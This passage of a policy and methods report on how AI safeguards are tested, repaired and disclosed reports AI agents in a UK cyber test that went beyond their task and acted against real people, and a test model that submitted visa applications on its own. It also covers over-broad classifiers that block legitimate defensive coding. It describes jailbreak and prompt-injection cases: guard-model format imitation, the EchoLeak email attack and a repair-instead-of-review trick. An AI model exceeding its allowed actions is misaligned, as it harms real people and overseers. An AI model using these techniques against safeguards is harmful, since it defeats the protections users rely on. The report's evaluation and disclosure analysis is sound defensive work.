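The ratio is easy to understand but becomes unstable when few people succeed unaided, which is likely for the most dangerous tasks. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. Suppose that each group has 20 people and that everyone has a 5% chance of success, with or without AI. There is still a 23% chance that nobody succeeds without AI and at least one person succeeds with it, which would give an infinite ratio. Reporting both success rates with confidence intervals would prevent this misreading.

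Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. By the usual approximation, detecting a fivefold increase takes about 28 people per group if the rate rises from 10% to 50%, but about 220 if it rises from 2% to 10%. They consider existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta inadequate because of small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. They also warn against treating a non-significant result as proof of safety. A developer who wants to claim that a model adds little should set a margin in advance and show that the effect lies within it.

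Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so trials have to use harmless substitute tasks, and results on these may not predict results on the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that a substitute predicts results on similar tasks, for example by requiring that it explain more than 25% of the variation, which could still leave nearly three quarters unexplained. Trials can also take months, by which time the developer may have released a new model. The team proposes estimating uplift from benchmark scores for minor updates and saving full trials for spot checks or worrying forecasts.

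These trials measure how much a model helps people, so testing its safeguards would also require comparing people who use the model with safeguards on to people who use it with them off. If the group with safeguards on did no better than people with only a search engine, within the margin set beforehand, that would be good evidence that the safeguards work against people like the participants. However, most volunteers are not skilled at jailbreaking, so the result would not extend to attackers who are. Testers could give another group the best jailbreak a red team had found and see whether it helped them complete the task.

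## From finding to fix: case reports of repairs and of real attacks

Most of what the public knows about repairs to AI security systems comes from case reports by the people who found a flaw or the company that fixed it. A good report can establish that a particular attack stopped working and how long the repair took, but it is much harder to learn from one whether the repair prevented any harm.

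### The stages of a repair

A repair starts with reproducing the attack, and the developer should run it enough times to estimate how often it works. If an attack succeeds once in 20 tries, ten failed attempts after the repair are weak evidence that the repair worked, because an unrepaired system would also withstand all ten about 60% of the time.

The developer then grades the flaw's severity to decide how urgently to repair it. Giving the same task to other available models helps with this grading. If they complete it without a jailbreak, the flaw gives attackers little they couldn't already get.

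To find the cause, the developer can change one part of the attack at a time and see which changes make it fail. Knowing the cause narrows the choice of remedy. The developer can clean the input by removing or neutralising suspicious parts, retrain the detector, or add another layer. Limiting the system's permissions instead reduces what an attack can do after it succeeds. An email assistant that cannot contact outside servers cannot send a mailbox's contents to one, whatever instructions it follows, though it may also lose functions that people want. The most drastic option is to withdraw access until a better remedy is ready.

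Most of these remedies can interfere with harmless use, so the developer has to measure false positives again. The developer also retests the system with the original attack and new ones, and keeps monitoring it, since an update may reintroduce the vulnerability or someone may find another way to attack it.

To show that a repair blocks a whole class of attacks and not just one example, the developer has to define the class and retest with attacks from that class that nobody used to design the repair.

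### A detector that judged the wrong text

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* follows one flaw through most of these stages. Some detectors are language models that receive a safety question and the text to be judged as a single input. An attacker can add a harmless passage that imitates this format. The detector may then judge that passage instead of the harmful request and let the request through.

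To find the cause, the study varied the added passage in attacks on Shieldstral, a detector from the French company Mistral AI. A full imitation of the format got all 75 harmful requests past the detector, while an instruction to disregard the request got none past it. In a smaller comparison of 39 requests, the attack never worked when the passage offered for grading was harmful. The attack evidently worked because the detector graded that passage instead of the request, not because it followed the attacker's instructions.

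Telling the detector to ignore instructions in the text made no difference, because the attack didn't rely on instructions. Neutralising the imitated labels or fencing off the untrusted text still let 88% to 93% of attacks succeed, contrary to the study's prediction that this would work.

The table compares other remedies. The first column of results gives the success rate of attacks whose type and wording the retrained detectors had not seen. The next gives false positives on harmless text with labels in it, such as forms and chat logs. The last gives the share of harmful passages the detector caught when they were in the added part of an otherwise harmless text.

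| Remedy | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless labelled text blocked | Harmful added passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 5.8% | 100% |
| Special markers around the untrusted text | 76.8% | 6.8% | 100% |
| Blocking any text that matches a list of suspicious labels | 23.2% | 58.6% | 100% |
| Scoring each part of the text separately | 23.4% | 9.8% | 100% |
| Retraining to score the whole text as at least as harmful as its worst part | 0.8–1.6% | 5.0% | 100% |
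| Retraining to give the verdict it would give without the added passage | 2.1% | 5.2% | 0.8% |

The list of labels was in English, and all the attacks that got past it used labels in other languages. It also blocked more than half of the harmless labelled text.

The last two rows show why a retest needs new attacks. Both kinds of retraining nearly stopped the original attack without adding false positives. But the second kind taught the detector to ignore the added passage, so an attacker could hide a harmful request there. A team that retested only the original attack could have missed this new vulnerability and released the detector.

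The better retraining took about 17 minutes on one graphics card. It changed Shieldstral's performance on ordinary text only slightly, though the test was too small to rule out a meaningful decline. The same method cut the attack's success rate on Meta's Llama Guard 3 from 82.0% to 2.5%, but with a worse side effect, as false positives on harmless text containing a harmless imitation rose from 2.4% to 22.5%.

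The figure of about 1% covers only requests that the detector, Shieldstral, flags when nobody is attacking it, and even then it flags less than half of harmful texts. Under this attack, it would have caught roughly 12% of all harmful texts before retraining and 46% afterwards. Retraining restored the detector's original ability but did not improve it.

An adaptive search with access to the retrained detector's scores still got 47 of 50 requests past it, using up to 300 queries per request. In 34 of those 47 cases, the imitation was in a position that appeared in only 162 of the 10,000 training attacks. In 26 of the 47, the search could also succeed by adding harmless text without any imitation, so part of the remaining weakness has a different cause. Trying 684 prepared variations, without using the scores to improve them, got only 4 of the 50 requests through.

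The repair therefore blocks nearly all of a defined set of attacks if the attacker cannot see the detector's scores. A vendor can hide the scores of a hosted detector, but anyone can download Shieldstral and read its scores. The study's author reported the attack to the makers of all five detectors in its main benchmark in October 2026, and none had replied when the paper came out.

### Cylance's antivirus in 2019

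AI detectors had similar problems before chatbots were common. Cylance, owned by BlackBerry, sold antivirus software that scored files with an AI model. In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber found that the model was strongly biased towards files resembling a particular video game, and that adding material from the game to malicious software could make the model classify it as harmless. According to Skylight's summary, preserved in the AI Incident Database, this worked for all ten of the leading malicious programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

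According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on a list of trusted programs, perhaps to avoid false positives. If that was the reason, an earlier repair had caused the flaw. Cylance disputed Skylight's claim that the method was a universal bypass.

Skylight published on July 18 without telling Cylance first. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the researchers did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability and that the project took them about a week. Jonathan Spring's official record of the case for CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates repairs of software flaws, dates the patch to July 21, three days after publication. The record shows a severity score of 0 only because every field used to calculate it is blank.

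Cylance said it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability and sent the patch to customers automatically. An outsider could have tested the fix by adding material from other popular programs to malware, since a model that gave too much weight to material from one game might do the same with others. It is unknown whether criminals used the method during those three days.

### Disclosures to the makers of six detectors

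The team that tested six detectors with altered prompts took much longer to complete its disclosures. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, another version of the paper discussed earlier, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) write that they first told vendors in February 2024 and finished disclosing in April 2025. All the companies agreed to publication.

Those 14 months cover separate disclosures to several companies, so they do not measure how long any repair took. The team's disclosure statement includes no repair dates and no information on whether anyone had exploited the flaws. A vendor's agreement to publication is also weak evidence of a repair, since the vendor might consider the flaw minor or already well known.

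The paper does allow one comparison between an old product and its replacement, though the comparison doesn't show what prompted the new version. The second version of Protect AI's detector, released in April 2024, missed an average of 20% of prompt injections with altered characters, down from 77% for the first version. It still missed an average of 68% of those with altered words, down from 95%.

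### EchoLeak and later flaws in Copilot

EchoLeak was a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot read the email while answering the employee's question, it could leak confidential data without the employee clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past several layers of defense in turn, including a prompt-injection detector and a filter on links.

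Researchers at Aim Security, a startup, found the flaw after about three months of studying Copilot and told Microsoft in January 2025. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss described the repair to Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May. Gruss says the repair took five months, while Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May, which would make it about four. Gruss considered the repair very slow and thought one reason was that the right teams at Microsoft had to learn about a new kind of flaw. Aim published on June 11, after the repair.

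The remedies combined two of the approaches described above, limiting access and cleaning the input. Microsoft reportedly added options to block Copilot's access to outside messages in some situations and began removing certain links and images from incoming text.

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity and that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in real attacks. Microsoft was in the best position to know, because Copilot runs on its servers, but it also had a stake in the answer. Victims could have done little to check the claim, because the attack made Copilot hide where its instructions had come from. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak, which targeted a real product, the first real-world exploit of its kind, although the only known attackers were the researchers.

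Similar flaws soon appeared elsewhere in Copilot. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes two that the security company Varonis found. Varonis reported the first, in the personal version of Copilot, in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. The second, SearchLeak, affected the search tool for businesses and became public in June 2026, after Microsoft fixed it. Microsoft again found no evidence of malicious use. In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the attack sent the stolen data out through a Microsoft service that Copilot's security rules allowed.

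Three disclosed flaws show that Microsoft had repaired individual examples while the class of attack remained open. They affected different products or features, so they don't show that any particular patch failed, although The Next Web says each got past protections that the previous fix should have established. The Next Web also counts all three disclosures within six months, but EchoLeak and SearchLeak became public about a year apart. Gruss, like the NCSC, blames the mixing of instructions and data, and thinks that closing the class would take a new design or extra controls.

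### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

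Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. Before launch, the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The later discovery of a narrow jailbreak is compatible with that result, because a search for broad techniques can easily miss a narrow one.

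The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with the White House by phone. It is unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic, and Amazon would not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested the model.

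Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, to review the report. Kahn, citing Moussouris, writes that Fable refused to review code for security problems but agreed to repair the same code. Fable had to find the flaws to repair them, so an attacker could use the repairs to locate flaws in someone else's software.

Fortune (2026) reports that officials held that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic disputed this by giving the exploit task to eight other models, most of them its own older or smaller ones, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and Moussouris reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that also disputed the government's case, though many had probably not seen Amazon's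 report.

Whether the finding counts as a jailbreak depends on what the safeguards were meant to block. In a description published after the relaunch, Anthropic classed fixing simple flaws in code as harmless and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, though it often blocks the latter as a precaution. It does intend to block writing exploits. By that standard, the one exploit demonstration was a real failure of the safeguards with little consequence, and the rest of the finding was a minor lapse at most.

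The repair was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them very strong. Mythos began returning to some American organisations after the government approved this on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. The full time to repair is unknown because the date of Amazon's first report is unknown.

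The 99% applies to one technique, so it shows only that Anthropic blocked one example. The company describes the behaviour the technique unlocked as routine defensive work, so many of the blocks may be refusals of legitimate requests. It acknowledges that the new classifier stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but does not say by how much. Moussouris had predicted this before the repair, writing that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model less useful for defence. In another post, Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

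Anthropic later made a repair in the opposite direction, rewriting the rules of Fable's biology classifier to allow more harmless uses. The classifier was very broad at launch, which may be why Fable refused Gleave's question about sake. Anthropic writes that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A repair like this also needs testing with new attacks, because an attacker can try to disguise a harmful request as one of the newly allowed uses.

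On the day of the suspension, Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak of Fable that led to a harmful result. The statement covers only what people had reported to the company, so it does not establish that nobody had misused the model.

### Evidence of real misuse

Researchers found all the flaws described so far, and none of the accounts identifies a victim. Terrorists and criminals reportedly use jailbreaks too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can use AI to fix weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. They add that some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. They also write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

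These are second-hand summaries in an article that argues for better reporting of jailbreaks. They do not identify the models involved, or show that the answers were correct or that any attack succeeded because of them. If accurate, they are good evidence that dangerous groups are trying to get this help. That supports the threat models developers use, but it provides little information about how often safeguards fail. A group willing to use a chemical weapon may also be unable to make one.

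Stronger evidence would connect a particular conversation to a particular attack. A developer can tell from its logs that an account got past a refusal and what it received, and investigators can sometimes show what the user did next. Threat reports from developers can therefore establish individual cases of misuse fairly well. They are a poor basis for estimating how common misuse is, because they leave out users the developer didn't detect and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. An increase in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection.

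### Whether testing prevented attacks

Reddy and Gujral write that the disclosure of EchoLeak "prevented harm". That may be true, but there is no comparison group to show what would have happened if Aim Security had not looked. Nobody has measured how likely criminals were to find the flaw themselves. If they had a 2% chance each month, the chance that they would have found it was about 10% during a five-month repair, and would have been about 38% over two more years without a repair. At 0.1% a month, those figures fall to 0.5% and 2.4%.

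The absence of known exploitation doesn't settle the question either. Microsoft reported no exploitation of EchoLeak or SearchLeak. Even if it was right both times, by the zero-failure formula two cases without exploitation are compatible with attackers exploiting up to 78% of such flaws before a repair. Published cases are also not a random sample, since companies and researchers are probably more willing to publicise a flaw that caused no harm.

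Testing can also help attackers if researchers publish what they find. Skylight reduced this risk by withholding the name of the game. Cylance repaired its product in three days after a public disclosure, while Microsoft took at least four months after a private one. Public pressure may have made Cylance faster, but its repair may also have been much simpler, and two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

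Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a security patch. This is less of a problem for a hosted service such as Copilot, which Microsoft can repair for every customer at once, than for an open detector, whose users remain exposed until they replace their downloaded copy. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* was released with its code and test set before any vendor had replied, on the grounds that an informal description of the attack was already public.

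Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation publish the number of jailbreaks found in each model, their severity and the time taken to fix them. These figures would show which companies repair flaws quickly. Researchers would need additional data to learn whether the repairs prevented attacks.

After each discovery, the developer could search its own logs for earlier uses of the same technique and publish the result. Planting some known examples in the logs beforehand would show how many of them the search misses. The logs also have to go back far enough. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which would cover the three days between launch and suspension. The same retention period would be too short for a case like EchoLeak, which existed for at least four months before its repair.

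Developers could also count how often an attack is attempted after a repair. If strangers keep trying an attack that no longer works, the repair is probably stopping real attacks. Developers would have to exclude researchers and harmless users from the count, which would be difficult in Fable's case because the blocked requests look like ordinary debugging.

The overlap between independent teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain for attackers to find. If one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 5 are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The teams have found 30 of these, so about 30 remain. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. It will be too low if both teams find the same easy flaws.

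A randomised trial would provide the missing comparison group. A company could randomly choose which of its customers' AI agents get an extra round of red teaming first, then compare confirmed attacks on the two groups before testing the rest. The company would still repair every known flaw immediately. But the trial would have to be large. If 2% of agents were successfully attacked each year and the extra testing halved that rate, the company would need about 2,300 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

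## Who may test, who may report a flaw, and what is published

Only a developer can search its own logs or run a trial on its own customers, so outsiders depend on developers for much of the evidence about repairs. They also depend on developers for much of the evidence about flaws, because the developer usually decides who may test a product before release, how much a tester may see and which results the public can read. Each of these decisions affects what a published result means.

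### What outside testers can see

In early 2024, outside testers of the leading commercial models generally had only black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough, partly because a tester who sees only final answers can't study a system's filters separately.

Suppose one system has two layers that each independently stop 90% of attacks, while another has one layer that stops 99% and one that stops nothing. A black-box tester would measure the same 1% success rate on both. If attackers later find a way around one layer of the first system and the 99% layer of the second, the first system still stops 90% of attacks, while the second stops none.

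White-box access also allows stronger attacks. Testers who can see a model's internals can calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to an input would push it towards a harmful answer. If they can retrain the model, they can check whether it still has dangerous knowledge that it normally withholds but an undiscovered jailbreak might reveal. Casper and colleagues also want testers to see the developer's documents, training data and internal test results. They could then check whether a detector had been trained on the attacks used in the test.

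Giving testers more access raises the risk of leaks, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run any analysis without being able to copy the model, or having them work in secure rooms under legal agreements. Three of the paper's authors were at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, so they had an interest in wider access, but the point about filters holds regardless of that interest.

Some testers have since gained more access. The four companies that attacked GPT-6 Astra could see the verdicts from different stages of its safeguards, so their clean result is stronger evidence than the same result from people who saw only final answers. Readers can take this difference into account only if the developer says what access it gave.

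### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but only with the developers' permission. The public benefited from this access when the institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used the institute's jailbreaks to strengthen the product before launch, and readers could weigh the institute's findings against FAR.AI's clean result.

That access became uncertain in September 2026. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government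 had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A US official described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model, meant to ensure American systems were secure first.

Stan writes that Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither had replied to ITPro when Kelly (2026) published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. When it announced Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible.

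On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, adds that neither company immediately commented. Developers may now share unreleased models with the institute, but they can still choose not to. The institute can instead test a product after release, when attackers also have access to it.

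The institute had also cut back its own testing. In August, it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access and added live monitoring. The institute resumed most testing around October 1. The agents had internet access because real attackers have it, so the new controls make the tests safer but possibly less realistic.

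### Where to report a jailbreak

Anyone with an account can attack a released product, though the developer's usage policy may forbid it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people who find a jailbreak this way often have no good place to report it, and they recommend paid, year-round programmes. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and governments. They know the reporting channels firsthand, but people like them would also benefit from the programmes.

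The table lists the channels they describe as of August 2026. It also includes the terms of Anthropic's bug bounty for software flaws, which Anthropic posted on the reporting platform HackerOne on May 7, 2026. (A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.)

| Channel | Jailbreaks it accepts | Conditions or response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weapons bounty | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Admission by the company; confidentiality agreement covering all prompts, answers and findings |
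| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Admission by the company; no disclosure without consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic's cyber channel | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone; no payment and no confidentiality agreement; publication timed with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's software bounty | None, but the terms give an email address for them | No disclosure of a vulnerability before written confirmation |
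| Google's in-product feedback | Complaints about individual answers | No acknowledgement, and no way to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Model issues in general | Only an automated reply to a universal jailbreak Barton-Cooper reported in October 2025 |

Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting flaws, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe no other way to report them to Meta. They write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak directly. The email address in Anthropic's terms is a partial exception. Anthropic promises to reply within three business days to reports of vulnerabilities in its software and systems, but its terms do not clearly extend that promise to jailbreaks.

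The confidentiality agreements affect the public record most, because they can keep a flaw secret permanently, even after the developer has repaired it. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same flaw. Outside the bounty, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to report a flaw that affects several AI services to each organisation.

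The agreements may also discourage skilled testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a forum user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 but thought signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". A few forum posts are not enough to estimate how many skilled testers stay away. If many do, a bounty that ends without a winner is weaker evidence that the product is secure, because some of the people most likely to break it never tried.

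Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that, without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market. In an earlier programme, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system on weapons-related topics. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the top payout of its bug bounty to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), but this amount is reserved for exceptional critical findings and is not a standard price for a jailbreak.

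### The case for restricting reports

Google doesn't think a disclosure programme is the right way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The quick repair of the detector Shieldstral partly supports both views, since it stopped nearly all of a defined set of attacks but not an adaptive search. Google's argument is a stronger reason to think a repair may be incomplete than to refuse detailed reports, since a team working on a long-term solution also needs to know about new attacks.

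Secrecy before a repair is easier to justify, because a jailbreak may take great skill to find, but anyone can copy it once someone publishes the full prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and propose that confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers. Under their proposal, researchers could still describe their work in general terms once the developer has repaired the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers.

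Anthropic's cyber channel already allows much of this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure after the suspension of Fable 5, and they want a similar channel for weapons-related jailbreaks. But there may be a good reason to treat the two differently, because a jailbreak that exposes software flaws can help defenders repair them, while details of one that produces weapons instructions do little to protect the public.

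### Grading a jailbreak

Developers usually grade the severity of reports themselves, often using criteria they do not publish. A company that advertises its resistance to red teams has a reason to grade findings as minor, while a researcher who wants money or credit has a reason to present them as serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even FAR.AI, which has contacts inside the companies, finds that developers dispute severity and set repair dates on their own.

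After its dispute with the US government over the seriousness of the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
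- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor assigns CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the calculated level, for example if no repair is likely soon, but cannot lower it.

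Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at that point, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today it would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. A rating therefore needs a date, because a company's ratings can fall over the years as other tools catch up with its models, even if its safeguards stay the same.

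The minimum makes it harder for a developer to play down a finding after scoring it, but the developer can still assign low initial scores. The draft names no outside body to settle disputes. A technique can score zero on discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, whereas a public one gets the full score. A bounty that paid by CJS level could therefore create a bad incentive by paying researchers less for keeping their findings secret.

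*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that two US government bodies, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, take in reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models and grade it. Its grading criteria resemble Anthropic's but also cover whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or throughout a long task by an agent. Government graders would be independent of the developer but not necessarily neutral, because US officials had already taken a side over Fable 5 and the National Security Agency gathers intelligence partly by exploiting flaws in computer systems.

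### Clearing houses and deadlines

Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent organisation modelled on CERT/CC, the centre that handled the Cylance case. Since 1988, CERT/CC has received reports of software flaws, arranged repairs with all the affected companies and then published advisories, so no single company can suppress a finding forever. The new organisation would do the same for jailbreaks, grade them consistently and pay researchers from a fund that developers support.

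In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Developers can still ignore the reports. The blank severity fields in CERT/CC's Cylance record also suggest that reports are easier to pass on than to assess.

Without a time limit, an embargo, an agreed period of silence while the developer makes a repair, could become permanent. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share the details after 30 days for the most serious ones and 45 days for the rest, unless there is a compelling security reason not to. Under its May terms, outsiders who find vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own systems must wait for written confirmation before disclosing them, with no limit on how long that wait can last.

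The right limit on an embargo is hard to choose. Microsoft took at least four months to repair EchoLeak, so a 45-day embargo would have expired while customers were still vulnerable, though the deadline might also have made Microsoft work faster. One option is a default limit that an independent coordinator can extend for stated reasons, so that neither the developer nor the researcher decides alone.

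### Legal protection and legal duties

Testers acting in good faith may still break a developer's usage policy by trying to produce harmful answers. Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Anthropic's May terms include one, but Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher has acted in good faith. This safe harbour may not protect people who test for jailbreaks, since jailbreaks are outside the programme's scope. One company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies.

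Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far outside evaluators took part, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The incident-reporting duties in both laws mostly concern harm that has already happened, so they usually don't cover a jailbreak that a researcher finds and nobody exploits.

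In October 2026, a White House task force told AI companies they must report and remedy security incidents involving their models. The task force's statement specified no penalties, according to an Axios report cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The order followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its test models had submitted visa applications through a government website, so it is unclear whether the order covers jailbreaks.

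Fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from acknowledging reports, because a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this may explain the silence they describe, but they don't show that it caused any company to ignore a report. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a page on a software vendor's website, the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such limits would reduce the risk of penalties from those agencies but not of private lawsuits.

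### What a clean result should include

Published results often lack the basic numbers a reader needs. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one measure reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, probably the Claude 2 result discussed earlier. None gave enough information to judge how far the trials depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary and leaves the full audit for separate publication, so the review is only a rough guide to what developers publish.

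A percentage alone leaves out the uncertainty. A failure rate of 0.2% could mean 1 failure in 500 trials or 10 in 5,000. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.005% to 1.1% in the first case and 0.10% to 0.37% in the second.

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, to be completed for each model and each kind of harm. The first five rows below condense the fields that matter most for a clean result. The last two rows are not in the template, but a reader needs them too.

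| What to publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The harm, the threat model and the testers' access | The result may not apply to other attackers |
| What counts as a trial, and the exact number of trials | Thousands of attempts may belong to a few searches |
| The exact number of successes in the same unit, and the number of answers per prompt | A rate per prompt differs from a rate per answer |
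| The correlation between trials | Near-copies provide less evidence than independent trials |
| How often the same test breaks a system known to be vulnerable, and how often it breaks an acceptable one | Without both rates, nobody can tell how strongly a failed attack favours safety |
| The judge's error rates | Missed successes look like safety |
| The false-positive rate at the same settings | A system that refuses everything would also pass |

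Developers already have the counts the template needs. Kaur writes that they have all the data it needs, but other figures in the table may take extra work, such as how often a test breaks an acceptable system or how often the judge is wrong. None of these figures shows how to break the product, so the danger of publishing a working attack is not a reason to withhold them.

### Results that nobody publishes

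Even complete reports can mislead if developers or researchers publish only some of them. Suppose that 100 independent teams each run one campaign against a product and 10 of them break it. If confidentiality agreements hide those 10 successes and the developer publishes the other 90 results, readers see only failed attacks. The zero-failure formula would then give them an upper bound of 3.3% on the success rate, when the actual rate is 10%.

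Selective publication can also make a product look weaker than it is. Researchers have more reason to write up an attack that works than a month of failed attempts, and journalists have more reason to report it. If only the 10 successful teams published, readers would see 10 breaks and no failures, and might conclude that anyone could break the product. Readers cannot assume that these two biases cancel out, because nobody knows how many results of either kind are missing.

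A company can also emphasise different findings in different documents. In its statement on the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic said that testers had not found a universal jailbreak before launch. According to CNAS, the model card for Fable 5 reports that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Both statements can be true if the jailbreak was not universal, but someone who read only the first would probably think Fable was harder to break.

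Kaur recommends that developers register their tests before deciding on release, stating the kinds of harm, how they will choose the test inputs, the smallest harm rate they want to detect and the criteria for the decision. A public register would let readers see which tests never led to a published result. Outside teams could register their campaigns too, with a budget and an end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish statistics on jailbreaks. These would be more useful with a count of unsuccessful searches, as a popular model may collect more reports just because more people attack it. The organisation could publish these counts while keeping the attacks confidential.
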